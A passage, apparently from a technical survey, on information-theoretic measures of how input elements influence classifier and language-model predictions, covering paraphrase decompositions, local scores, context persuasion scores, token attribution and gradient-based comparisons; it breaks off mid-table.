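Wang and colleagues suggest that wording matters less in longer texts because a long review expresses its sentiment several times, so no single phrase is decisive. The shares for the reviews fit this explanation better than the amounts in nats do. Wording has almost the same influence on SST-2 (0.039 nats) as on Amazon (0.036 nats), although Amazon reviews are nearly four times as long. Wording's share is larger on SST-2 mainly because the total is smaller.

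Paraphrasing may also have changed the meaning of short texts, as the embedding check in the previous section suggested for tweets. On SST-2, the average spread was 0.087 for paraphrases of the same review and 0.145 for different reviews, compared with 0.037 and 0.135 on Amazon. If a 20-word review loses one important adjective, nothing else in it may show what the writer thought.

The essays are the longest texts and have the largest wording share, so length can't be the whole explanation. A grader may have good reason to consider how well an essay is written, but a sentiment classifier should ideally respond only to the reviewer's opinion. The essays also answer just two prompts, so their meanings differ less than those of unrelated reviews.

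Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of paraphrases of the same text, after removing texts where the model seemed to be guessing. The model tended to give the correct label a higher probability for the paraphrase that was easier to read, and this tendency was stronger when the two differed more in reading level. The result held for reading tests, sentiment and essays.

### What the passage's share means

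Because the right option always comes first in the calculation, the passage's influence mainly measures how much the model's average confidence in the right answer differs between passages. The passage's share therefore doesn't show how much the model relies on the passage to find the answer. A model could need every passage and still have a passage influence of zero, if it answered all the questions with equal confidence after reading. The influence could also be positive for a model that ignored the passages and guessed from the questions and options, if some passages happened to come with easier questions. Measuring reliance would require removing the passage or swapping it for another and seeing how the answers change.

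The division also uses only one order of the chain rule, with the passage first. Each question belongs to a single passage, so revealing the question first would reveal which passage it is about. The passage could then add only the effect of its exact wording. In the small example above, the question's share would rise from 41% to 95%.

The published figures set an upper limit on the question's share in the reverse order. Because every question appears with every paraphrase of its passage, rewording has at least as much influence when the question is known as when it is not. The passage would therefore keep at least the published influence of its wording. On RACE++, that is 0.023 of the 0.298 nats, so the question could get at most 92%. The limits for MCTest and CMCQRD are 87% and 96%.

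Putting the question first in the model's input, as Wang and colleagues did, doesn't test this, because it changes the order in which the model reads the text but not the order of the chain rule. Their chain-rule order is natural for exam writers, who choose a passage and then write questions about it, but it doesn't support a general claim that questions matter about as much as passages on MCTest and RACE++.

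### The effect of having few questions per passage

To estimate a passage's average prediction, Wang and colleagues average over the questions that come with it, usually about four. As the previous section showed, averaging so few predictions makes the question's influence too small and the passage's influence too large by the same amount. They don't correct for this. Multiplying the question's influence by n/(n − 1), with n as the average number of questions per passage, gives a rough idea of the size of the problem:

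| Test set | Question's share, published | Question's share, corrected | Passage influence, published | Passage influence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 54.7% | 73% | 0.096 | 0.057 |
| RACE++ | 56.1% | 77% | 0.131 | 0.069 |
| CMCQRD | 72.7% | 89% | 0.079 | 0.032 |

The question's share is still highest for CMCQRD, so the main comparison still holds. But the passage's influence falls by 40% or more on every test set. Most of this reduction is probably in the influence of the passage's meaning rather than its wording, because every paraphrase of a passage comes with the same questions. If all of it is, the influence of meaning on RACE++ falls from 0.108 to about 0.046 nats, and wording's share of the passage's influence rises from 17.5% to about a third.

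The correction may also undo the reversal with GPT-4's questions. With four questions per passage, the question's share rises from 45.4% to about 61%. The passage then no longer has the larger share, though the question's share is still well below the corrected share for human-written questions.

This correction assumes that each passage's questions are independent samples of what someone could ask about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an exam writer may have planned the questions as a set. If the writer mixed easy and hard ones, four questions would represent the full range better than four random ones, and the correction would be too large. This applies especially to GPT-4's questions, since GPT-4 was instructed to vary the difficulty. No correction is needed if the aim is only to describe the questions already in the test.

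Wang and colleagues checked whether the number of questions affects the result. They ranked passages by number of questions, recomputed the question's share for different subsets, and found no direct effect. Sampling bias should have produced one. With a true share of 77%, for example, passages with three questions should give about 51% and passages with five about 62%. Their finding is therefore some evidence that the correction is too large, but not very strong evidence, because passages with different numbers of questions also differ in other ways. In RACE++, high-school passages have 3.3 questions on average, middle-school passages 4 and college passages 5.2, so the passages with the most questions are a mixture of easy and difficult ones.

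It would be better to keep the passages fixed, drop some of their questions at random, and see whether the question's share falls. Another check is to shuffle the questions, along with their saved predictions, among the passages. Any passage influence that remains after shuffling is due to chance. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this kind of correction for mutual information between parts of an AI system's setup and its tasks, and reports the estimates with and without it. Neither check would require running Llama-2 again.

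### How far to trust the paraphrases

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 probably changed the meaning of some texts when paraphrasing them. They automatically scored the paraphrases for similarity of meaning and for how many words had changed, but they don't report asking people to compare the texts.

Accuracy on the paraphrases fell by 1.4 percentage points on IMDb, 6.7 on MCTest, 10.5 on CMCQRD and 14.8 on the essays. CMCQRD is the strangest case, because it has one of the largest drops but the smallest wording influence, 0.012 nats.

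One explanation is that the method compares the paraphrases with each other, not with the original. If all eight paraphrases leave out the same detail, the model may get a question wrong every time. Its predictions then hardly vary, so the wording influence is small even though rewriting the passage did a lot of damage. A small wording influence therefore doesn't show that the model would give the same answer to the original text. Comparing the average prediction for the paraphrases with the prediction for the original would reveal this damage.

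The measured influence of wording also depends on the range of reading levels. Rewriting a story for professionals and then for 11-year-olds changes it much more than an editor normally would, so the published figures may overstate the influence of ordinary rewording. They could also understate the influence of changes that the paraphrases don't include, such as spelling mistakes or dialect.

### Figures that conflict

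The study has several other inconsistencies besides the RACE++ question influence. In the comparison of results with and without the filter for questions about a text's exact wording, the unfiltered passages have an influence of 0.120 nats, but their meaning alone has 0.135. This is impossible because the influence of meaning is part of the passage's influence. The accuracy, meaning and wording figures in that row are identical to those for RoBERTa in another table, so someone probably copied them by mistake. The total, question and passage figures add up and may be correct.

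The comparison with GPT-4's questions uses the same row for the human-written questions. The row's question share, 57.7%, is close to the 56.1% in the main results, so the mistake probably doesn't affect that comparison much. In the results for other models, the meaning and wording figures for Longformer on MCTest are the same as Llama-2's and add up to 0.096 nats, although Longformer's passage influence is 0.133.

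Wang and colleagues also write that meaning's share of the passage's influence is largest on MCTest and smallest on CMCQRD. Their figures show the opposite, 70.6% on MCTest and 83.8% on CMCQRD. They then attribute the result to MCTest's passages being the most similar in meaning, which fits the figures but not the claim.

The February 2024 preprint by Wang and colleagues already contained the wrong RACE++ figure, the impossible unfiltered row and the reversed claim. These errors don't change the main pattern in the question's share, but they make the split between meaning and wording less reliable. The code is public, so it should be possible to recompute the doubtful figures.

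### Related and later studies

In an earlier study, *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications* (2021), Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to separate the surface of a text from its content. They trained one classifier on the full text and another on a few superficial features, such as how much of the text was punctuation or common words like "the". The difference between the classifiers' losses estimates how much the rest of the text reveals about the true label. This estimate is about 0.25 nats higher for deciding whether one sentence follows from another than for classifying IMDb reviews.

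Zhu and colleagues credit the superficial features first, so the content gets credit only for what those features can't explain. Wang and colleagues use the reverse order. Zhu and colleagues also measure information about the true label, not the predicted one.

Wording accounts for a much larger share of the information in the text itself. *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024) estimates that each clause of a spoken story carries about 40 bits, about half from meaning and half from wording. This is consistent with the 6% for IMDb because a sentiment classifier can ignore most of the differences between sentences.

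*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) notes that language models are still sensitive to wording, and that even small spelling errors can change their output. The later study closest to Wang and colleagues' is *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* by Kunievsky and Evans (2025). They don't cite the earlier work, but they use the same split for categorical outputs and add a third part for the uncertainty that remains once both the meaning and the wording are known.

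In their example, five Llama and Gemma models make two decisions about loan applicants, whether to approve the loan and how to rate the risk from 1 to 5. Each decision has 12 applicant profiles and 10 wordings of the instructions, and every profile appears unchanged with every wording. This avoids the problem of questions that belong to only one passage. The two Gemma models responded mostly to the profile. The smaller Llama models were often uncertain even when the profile and instructions were fixed, and the largest Llama responded strongly to the profile but also noticeably to the wording.

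Kunievsky and Evans divide by the entropy of the answers, not by the total influence, so their shares are not directly comparable with those above. For IMDb, wording accounts for 6.0% of the total influence but about 4% of the entropy, assuming the predictions are evenly split between positive and negative.

Kunievsky and Evans also checked their paraphrases more carefully. They translated each prompt through several languages and back into English, used GPT-4.1 to reject paraphrases that changed the meaning, and had two people judge 200 pairs from their main experiment. One judged that 95% of the pairs kept the original intent, and the other 91%. In that experiment, the models estimated quantities such as waiting times, and Kunievsky and Evans divided the variance of the answers instead of the entropy. Meaning accounted for about 20% of the variance in the smaller Llama models and about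 50% in the larger models. In one social-planning task, however, wording accounted for 69% of the variance in one model's answers and meaning for 16%.

The loan results have a different sampling bias, because Kunievsky and Evans estimate the probabilities by counting 25 answers to each prompt, while Wang and colleagues read them directly from the model. By the approximation in the previous section, this makes the entropy too low by about 0.02 nats with two possible labels and 0.08 nats with five, if the model uses all of them. Most of this shortfall appears as extra influence for wording. The bias is about four times as large for the risk ratings as for the approvals, so it could explain part of why wording seems to matter more for the ratings. Kunievsky and Evans suggest that neighbouring ratings are easy to confuse, which may also contribute. Shuffling each applicant's answers among the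 ten versions of the instructions would show how much of the difference comes from the bias.

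## From dataset averages to a single prediction

Mutual information describes a classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset, but someone whose loan application was rejected usually wants to know about that one decision. The average can be a poor guide to a single decision. In the example from the first section, where 99% of inputs are A and 1% are B, the mutual information is 0.013 nats, but the prediction for B lies 1.31 nats from the average prediction, a hundred times as much.

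The 1.31 is already a score for a single input, because mutual information is the average of these divergences. But other scores have the same average, and for a particular prediction, an element's score can be positive under one and negative under another.

### Three scores for one input

Let q(y) be the probability of label y when one element is unknown, which we get by marginalization, and let p(y|x) be the probability for the complete input. The pointwise mutual information between the element and a single label, given the other elements, is

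ln [p(y|x) / q(y)].

It is positive if the element makes the label more likely. A negative score means that the element is evidence against the label.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 without the last sentence of a review and 0.5 with it. The sentence scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.588 nats for "positive" and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.609 nats for "negative". The two scores differ in size because they depend on the ratio of the probabilities. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.10 gives a score of 2.303 nats, while raising one from 0.90 to 0.99 gives only 0.095.

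Information gain covers all the labels at once. It weights each label's pointwise score by the label's new probability and adds them up:

Σ p(y|x) ln [p(y|x) / q(y)].

This is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the element, so it is never negative. For the review, it is 0.5 × (−0.588) + 0.5 × 1.609 = 0.511 nats. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) calls it half-pointwise mutual information because it averages over labels but not over inputs.

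The entropy drop, H(q) − H(Y|X=x), measures how much more certain the prediction becomes. In the review example, the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, so the drop is −0.368, although the information gain is 0.511 nats.

| Prediction without the element | Prediction with it | Information gain | Entropy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.511 | −0.368 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
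| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.758 | 0 |

In the last row, the element reverses the classifier's prediction, but the entropy drop is zero because the classifier is equally certain before and after. Information gain is positive but doesn't show which label became more likely, so we need the pointwise scores to determine that.

The two scores still have the same average. In the running model from the section on dividing the total, these are the scores for X₂ when X₁ is 0:

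| Value of X₂ | Probability of label 1 without X₂ | With X₂ | Information gain | Entropy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.028 | −0.110 |
| Average | | | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Both columns average to 0.032 nats, the conditional influence of X₂. Their formulas differ only in that information gain contains −Σ p(y|x) ln q(y) where the entropy drop contains −Σ q(y) ln q(y). Since p(y|x) averages to q(y) over all the values the element could take, the two terms have the same average.

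When we reveal elements one at a time, the entropy drops also add up to the total drop, as in the earlier InfoSHAP example, but the information gains don't add up to the total gain. For the same input, X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1, revealing X₁ and then X₂ gives information gains of 0.193 and 0.028, a sum of 0.221, while revealing both at once gives 0.082. The sum is larger because the second step partly reverses the first, and information gain is positive whichever way the prediction moves. Making the gains add up requires a further rule, such as the Shapley versions described earlier.

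Because of the small-sample bias described earlier, the estimated entropy drop is too low on average, while the estimated information gain is too high. The gain can become enormous if every sampled prediction gives almost no probability to a label that the complete input makes likely.

### Which properties should a local score have?

Neuroscientists faced this problem before machine learning researchers because they want to know how much a neuron's response reveals about a particular stimulus, such as one image. The stimulus corresponds to a classifier's input and the response to its predicted label. Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*, point out that infinitely many local scores average to the same mutual information. For example, adding 0.1 to the scores of half the inputs and subtracting 0.1 from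 the rest leaves the average unchanged. *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, which simulates part of a worm's nervous system, had already noted that there was no consensus on which score is best.

One popular choice is stimulus-specific information, which reverses the direction of the question. It measures how much the response reduces uncertainty about which stimulus produced it. *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly* uses it to study how sensitive cells in the retina are to different directions of motion. Here it is alongside the other two scores for the first section's example, with A and B equally common:

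| Score | Input A | Input B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy drop | 0.363 | 0.188 | 0.275 |
| Information gain | 0.293 | 0.258 | 0.275 |
| Stimulus-specific information | 0.232 | 0.319 | 0.275 |

A scores higher on the first two measures and B on the third. The prediction for A is more certain, but B's usual label identifies its input better. Label 2 comes from B 89% of the time, while label 1 comes from A 82% of the time.

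Laquitaine and colleagues propose choosing between scores by means of axioms:

1. Completeness: the scores average to the mutual information.
2. Locality: changing how the system responds to one stimulus, or how common that stimulus is, has almost no effect on the scores of very different stimuli.
3. Positivity: no score is negative.
4. Additivity: the score for two responses together is the score for the first plus what the second adds once the first is known.
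5. Insensitivity to irrelevant features: when we divide a stimulus's score among its features, any feature that is independent of the response gets zero.

Positivity and additivity imply that processing the response further can't raise any stimulus's score. The entropy drop breaks this rule. Suppose half of all reviews get probabilities of 0.5 for "four stars", 0.5 for "five stars" and 0 for "bad", and the other half get a probability of 1 for "bad". Merging the first two labels into "good" adds no information, but it doubles the entropy drop for a good review from 0.347 to 0.693 nats. The information gain stays at 0.693 nats.

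Information gain satisfies the first four axioms except locality. It compares each prediction with the average prediction, so its value for one input depends on all the others. If the classifier's prediction for B changed to match its prediction for A, the gain for A would fall from 0.293 to zero, even though nothing about A had changed.

Laquitaine and colleagues construct a score that satisfies all five. It uses Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution of responses changes when the stimulus changes slightly. They add random noise to the stimulus, compute the average Fisher information at each noise level, and integrate over all noise levels from zero to infinity. Half of this integral, averaged over stimuli, equals the mutual information. The integral is a sum over features, so it gives each pixel of an image its own score.

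In one test, a simulated neuron is equally sensitive to every stimulus, but the stimuli cluster around two values. The new score peaks midway between the clusters, where a small change in the stimulus most affects what an observer would infer from the response. Stimulus-specific information is lowest at that midpoint, and the entropy drop is the same everywhere.

They don't prove that theirs is the only score to satisfy the axioms. Locality also seems more natural for neurons than for many classifiers, because it requires a distance between inputs. That makes sense for pixel brightness but is much harder to define for words or a "region" column. People also sometimes want the score to depend on other inputs. A rejected applicant, for example, may well be asking why the decision differed from the usual one, which is a question about the average. So information gain is a reasonable default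 for classifiers with text or table inputs, as long as the explanation states the comparison population.

### Contexts before a question

With language models, the element of interest is often a piece of text that comes before a question, such as a search result or a user's claim. Du and colleagues define the persuasion score of a context c for a question as the information gain over possible answers a:

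persuasion(c) = Σ p(a|c,question) ln [p(a|c,question) / p(a|question)].

The susceptibility of the question is the average persuasion score over contexts:

susceptibility = Σ p(c) × persuasion(c) = I(answer;context|question).

The second equality holds because p(a|question) is the average of the model's answers over all contexts, which makes this the KL form of mutual information.

The persuasion score changes if the reference is the model's answer to the bare question instead of its average answer over contexts. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du et al., 2025) describes the score this way, as a comparison of the answers before and after adding the context. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.5 to a bare question, 0.9 after one context and 0.7 after another, and the contexts are equally common. The average over contexts is 0.8. The persuasion scores relative to that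 average are 0.037 and 0.028 nats, and their mean, the susceptibility, is 0.032. The scores relative to the bare answer are 0.368 and 0.082, with a mean of 0.225. This mean is 0.193 higher than the susceptibility, and the difference is the divergence between the average answer and the bare one.

Susceptibility therefore leaves out any effect that all the contexts share. If every context changed the answer from "no" to "yes", the susceptibility would be zero. To test whether a model resists misleading claims, it is better to use the answer the model gives without any context as the reference, although the average is then no longer a mutual information.

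Du and colleagues tested six models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family released in 2023. They took 122 relations, such as a country's capital, from YAGO, a database of facts. For each relation they chose 50 real entities and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. They then built 600 contexts from templates, with equal numbers of plain statements, negations and assertive statements such as "Definitely, the capital of...". The questions were either open or yes/no. To save computation, they used next-token probabilities instead of the probabilities of full answers.

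The table gives the share of relations with a statistically significant result. The first row shows the range across all six models, and the other rows are for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

| Result | Open questions | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts that mention the entity are more persuasive than those that don't | 95–100% | 83–100% |
| Negations and plain statements differ in persuasiveness | 74% | 88% |
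| Contexts are more persuasive when the model adopts their answer | 59% | 34% |
| Invented entities are more susceptible than real ones | 60% | 50% |

Assertive statements were more persuasive than plain ones for most yes/no questions but for few open ones. Negations were more persuasive for some relations and less for others.

The third row shows why the name "persuasion" can be misleading. For two thirds of the relations, yes/no contexts that changed the model's answer didn't score significantly higher than those that left it unchanged. This makes sense because the score counts any change in the probabilities, including one that strengthens the original answer.

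Du and colleagues expected susceptibility to be lower for entities that appeared more often in the training data. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the correlation between susceptibility and how often an entity appeared near its answer in that data was −0.23, which is in the expected direction but weak. The clearer pattern was that susceptibility was rarely high for very familiar entities, while it ranged from low to high for unfamiliar ones.

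The choice of contexts may explain some of the weakness. Each entity appears in only 6 of the 600 contexts, and all the contexts have equal weight, so 99% of the average comes from statements about other entities. The score for Slovenia's capital mostly reflects how the model reacts to claims about the capitals of other places. A distribution closer to real use, such as the passages a search system retrieves for each question, would give a more useful score, but it would require running the model on each passage. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) reduces this computation with an estimate from Fisher information.

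### Persuasion towards a target

Nguyen and colleagues address the persuasion score's failure to show which answer a context favors. In their example, a multiple-choice question asks for Austria's official language, and the model initially gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. One context raises the probability of German to 1, and another does the same for English. Both contexts get the same persuasion score, ln 4 or 1.386 nats, even if both were meant to elicit "German".

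Their targeted persuasion score requires the user to choose a target distribution, usually one that gives a single answer a probability of 1. The score is

W(answers without context, target) − W(answers with context, target).

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest weighted total of probability that must move between answers to turn one distribution into the other. The user also sets the weight of each move. In the basic version, every move from a wrong answer to the target has a weight of 1, so the score is the rise in the target's probability. The first context scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the second 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

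Pointwise mutual information for "German" would also separate the two contexts, but it treats all wrong answers alike. The distance-based version of the targeted score can account for near misses. For film ratings from 0 to 9, the distance between two ratings is their difference divided by 9. With a target of 9, the score equals the rise in the average rating divided by 9. A context that raises the average from 3 to 6 therefore scores 0.33, even if the model never gives a 9.

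The rating formula assigns zero distance to moving probability from an answer that isn't a rating, so a context that made the model refuse to give a number would appear to bring it closer to the target. Rescaling the probabilities of the ten ratings to sum to 1, and reporting the share of other answers separately, avoids this.

The main experiment used Qwen 2.5 models and invented reviews of 1,000 films. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues put nine positive reviews and one negative review in the context, and tried the negative review in each of the ten positions. It lowered the distance-based score more at the beginning or end than in the middle. This pattern appeared in all four model sizes, but not in the ratings the models printed. It was less clear in a Gemma model.

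They also checked whether detailed definitions of "left" and "right" bring a model's labels for political sentences closer to those of experts. The definitions barely helped on average, with scores of 0.016 for economic sentences and 0.011 for social ones. Five labelled examples helped more on average with social sentences (0.062) but moved the economic labels away from the experts' (−0.072). The persuasion score would have been positive for both shifts.

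Adding a direction removes the targeted score's link to the total influence. When the basic version is measured from the average answer over contexts, it always averages to exactly zero, because falls in the target's probability below its average cancel the rises above it. The targeted score is a good way to compare individual contexts, but it can't replace susceptibility as a measure of how much contexts matter overall.

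### Scoring the tokens of a prompt

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply pointwise mutual information to each token of a prompt. The "label" is the entire response that the model gave. The score of token j is

A_j = ln [p(response|prompt) / p(response|prompt with token j unknown)].

The numerator is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token of the response. The denominator needs marginalization, and the method gets it from the language model itself, without a separate generator:

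1. Put each token in the vocabulary, in turn, at position j.
2. Multiply the model's probability for that token, given the tokens before it, by its probability for the rest of the prompt after it.
3. Divide by the sum of these products over the vocabulary. By Bayes' rule, the result is the probability of each token given the rest of the prompt.
4. Use these probabilities as weights to average the probability of the original response.

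For example, suppose the prompt is a one-line review that contains "great", and the response is "positive" with probability 0.9. Given the other words, the token in that position is "great" with probability 0.5, "dull" with 0.3 and "long" with 0.2. The response would be "positive" with probability 0.1 if the token were "dull" and 0.4 if it were "long". The denominator is 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.56, so "great" scores ln(0.9/0.56) = 0.474 nats.

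This method replaces the random draws of conditional sampling with a sum over the whole vocabulary, so it avoids the bias from a small number of draws and has no settings to choose. However, it requires a lot of computation, because every position needs a run for each of tens of thousands of tokens. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting the sum to the most probable tokens.

The average always includes the original token, which limits that token's score. As with duplicated elements, a token that is predictable from the rest of the prompt scores low, however much the response depends on it. If its probability given the rest of the prompt is 0.99, its score can't exceed −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats.

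Shilpika and colleagues computed the scores for seven prompts and eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They found that tokens with scores near zero were mostly easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. The ceiling partly explains this pattern. In a more informative test, they replaced each token with its most likely alternatives and generated new responses. The responses varied more when the token's score was far from zero, in either direction.

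They also compared the method with five gradient-based and perturbation-based methods, using four measures of how well the scores predict the effect of changing the prompt. In most cases it did about as well as the others or better. Seven prompts are too few to rank the methods, but the result is encouraging for a method that has no settings to tune.

A negative score means that the response would be more likely, on average, if the token were unknown. In one case, a small Llama model read a passage about the Cassini space probe and gave a muddled answer when asked for the probe's launch date. The text was introduced by the word "Passage", and the second half of that word had a negative score. The most likely alternative to it would have turned the word into something like "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the model began its response with "The answer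 is 1997".

The score helped them find a weak spot in the prompt, but it didn't predict the improvement. Strictly, it meant that other tokens would make the same muddled response more likely. The score always applies to one exact wording of the response, so a token can also score highly because it affects the phrasing rather than the answer. Splitting the score among the response's tokens would help distinguish these cases. The chain rule allows this, and the same runs provide the probabilities.

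### From one prediction back to the model

An input can score zero for a single prediction even when the model uses it. Suppose low, middle and high incomes are equally common and give approval probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, so income has an information gain of zero for a middle-income applicant and 0.193 nats for everyone else. An explanation of the middle-income decision would leave income out, although a low or high income would have changed the probability by 0.3.

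Large scores can mislead too, especially if someone picks the most striking examples. In the lopsided case at the start of this section, generalizing from B would overstate the mutual information a hundredfold. Choosing inputs at random removes this bias but may require many inputs. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no B, and the average score would then be close to zero.

Over a representative sample, information gains and entropy drops average to the mutual information, but pointwise scores do so only if we draw each label from the output distribution. Explanations usually concern the most probable label. In the running model, the pointwise scores of the whole input for that label average 0.462 nats, about twice the mutual information of 0.225 nats.

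## Comparison with gradient-based attribution

Mutual information compares predictions across all the inputs that occur, while gradient-based methods measure the effect of tiny changes around one input. For very small changes, a certain gradient score closely approximates the mutual information. For larger changes, the two can differ greatly, mainly because a confident classifier's output barely changes when its input changes slightly.

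### What the gradient scores compute

Let f(x) be the probability of the label we want to explain. There are three common scores for element j:

| Method | Score of element j | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ | Nothing in particular |
| Gradient times input | xⱼ ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ | How fast f changes as the whole input scales up |
| Integrated gradients | (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα | f(x) − f(x′) |

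In a linear model, the gradient for each input element is its coefficient, and the sum of gradient times input over all elements equals the prediction minus the intercept. For text, a network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Each word therefore has a gradient for every number in its embedding, and we have to combine these into one score.

Gradient times input can fail completely in a deep network. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* describes an image classifier that gave the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961. The gradient-times-input scores added up to only 0.000046, and the highest were for irrelevant pixels below a bridge. When the researchers darkened the photograph, the prediction hardly changed until the brightness had fallen to about a fifth of the original. The output was saturated,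 so close to its maximum that small changes to the image had almost no effect.

Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between a baseline x′, such as a black image, and the real input x. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the sum of the scores within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The steps normally follow a straight line. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths produce scores with the same sum but may give two interchangeable elements different scores.

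### Small changes and Fisher information

Suppose element j varies randomly by a small amount δ while the rest of the input stays fixed at x. We can find the mutual information between δ and the predicted label in three steps:

1. The probability of each label y changes by about δ g(y), where g(y) = ∂p(y|x)/∂xⱼ. The average prediction changes by the mean of δ times g(y).
2. The KL divergence between two very similar distributions is about half the sum of their squared differences, each divided by the label's probability. From one prediction to the average prediction, this is ½ (δ − mean of δ)² Σ g(y)²/p(y|x).
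3. The mutual information is the average of these divergences. Averaging turns the squared deviation of δ into its variance, so

I ≈ ½ Var(δ) F, where F = Σ p(y|x) [∂ ln p(y|x)/∂xⱼ]².

F is the Fisher information, the squared gradient of the log probability, averaged over labels drawn from the output distribution. Squaring is necessary because the probabilities must sum to 1, which makes the unsquared gradients average to zero.

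In *Information transfer with small-amplitude signals*, Kostal and Lansky (2010) derived a general version of this formula to study neurons that respond to weak signals. For several inputs, the mutual information is half the trace of the product of the Fisher information matrix and the inputs' covariance matrix. In *Information capacity in the weak-signal approximation*, Kostal (2010) points out that this formula separates the properties of the system from those of its inputs.

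A gradient measures how sensitive the classifier's output is to an input, but not how much the input varies, so it depends on the units of measurement. If a loan table lists income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the gradient becomes 1,000 times as large. The Fisher information becomes a million times as large, but the variance becomes one-millionth as large, so the mutual information stays the same.

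Under this formula, the division problem from earlier disappears when the elements vary independently. The covariance matrix is then zero off the diagonal, so the total is the sum of the element influences. Synergy between independent elements therefore comes only from changes too large for this approximation.

### When the changes are large

Take a classifier with one element, x, that gives label 1 the probability p = sigmoid(4x) = 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). The table compares the exact mutual information with the Fisher estimate at x = 0 when two values of x are equally likely:

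| Values of x | Mutual information (nats) | Fisher estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |
| −0.25 and 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.500 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.603 | 2.000 |

The estimate is very accurate in the first row, but in the last it exceeds 0.693 nats, the most information that two labels can carry. It can do so because it grows with the square of the change and has no upper limit.

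The prediction p is 0.018 when x is −1 and 0.982 when x is 1. The element carries 0.603 of a possible 0.693 nats, yet the gradient of p at either input is only 0.07, compared with 1.0 at the midpoint. Someone who looked only at the gradient at either input would conclude that x hardly matters.

The Fisher information is also misleading here, though less so. It is 14 times larger at the midpoint (4) than at either input (0.283), whereas the squared gradient of p is 200 times larger. At x = 1, 98% of the Fisher information comes from the unlikely label, whose log probability still changes quickly. But the value at x = 1 gives an estimate of 0.141 nats, less than a quarter of the true figure.

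The gradient is accurate for small changes, since changing x from 1 to 1.01 would have almost no effect on the output. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) argues that people usually want to know what would happen if they removed an element or changed it substantially. They can't rely on the gradient for this unless they know the model is roughly linear over that range.

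### Baselines and input distributions

For x = 1, integrated gradients from a baseline of x = 0 give an attribution of 0.982 − 0.5 = 0.482. This recovers the large effect that the gradient at x = 1 misses, but the attribution depends on the baseline. A baseline of x = −1 would give 0.964, and a baseline of x = 1 would give zero.

Choosing a baseline is especially awkward for a yes/no column. If the table codes "no" as −1 and "yes" as 1, a baseline of zero represents an applicant who can't exist. If it codes "no" as 0, the same baseline means "no", so the column gets a score of zero for every applicant who answered no. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes this problem for images, where a black baseline gives dark pixels low scores even if they matter. It also suggests that there may be no single baseline that suits every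 input.

Another option is to draw baselines at random from the data. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then add up to f(x) minus the average prediction for the baselines. In the example, that average is 0.5, so the scores again add up to 0.482. The reference is now the average prediction, as it is for mutual information.

The input distribution affects mutual information much as the baseline affects integrated gradients. If x = 1 for 99% of inputs, the mutual information falls from 0.603 to 0.036 nats. Integrated gradients from a fixed baseline of zero still give 0.482 for x = 1, but random baselines give 0.010, because most of those baselines are now also 1.

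Even with random baselines, integrated gradients subtract probabilities, while mutual information compares their logarithms and averages over labels. The results still differ when integrated gradients are applied to ln p(y|x). If the inputs −1 and 1 are equally common, integrated gradients give 2.000 for label 1 at x = 1, while the pointwise mutual information is ln(0.982/0.5) = 0.675. The values differ because integrated gradients subtract the average of the log probabilities, while pointwise mutual information subtracts the logarithm of the average probability.

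### Fast estimates from Fisher information

Fisher information is useful when sampling would take too long. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* uses it to estimate susceptibility, the mutual information between contexts and a model's answer, without running the model on every context. The estimate treats a context as a small random change to the embedding of the question, so it needs only gradients for the question.

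The covariance of these changes is unknown, so the method assumes that they average to zero, are equally large in every direction and are uncorrelated. The estimate is then the trace of the Fisher matrix. The method includes only the most probable answer tokens. The paper acknowledges that the assumptions about the changes have no theoretical basis and relies on experiments to justify them.

The gradient-based estimate was 70 times as fast as sampling 256 contexts per question and 30 times as fast as sampling 128. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 48,800 questions, it cut the time from 10 hours to 20 minutes, but computing gradients took about twice as much memory.

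Its agreement with sampling was moderate. Across 14 models, the rank correlations were:

| Questions | Rank correlation with sampling |
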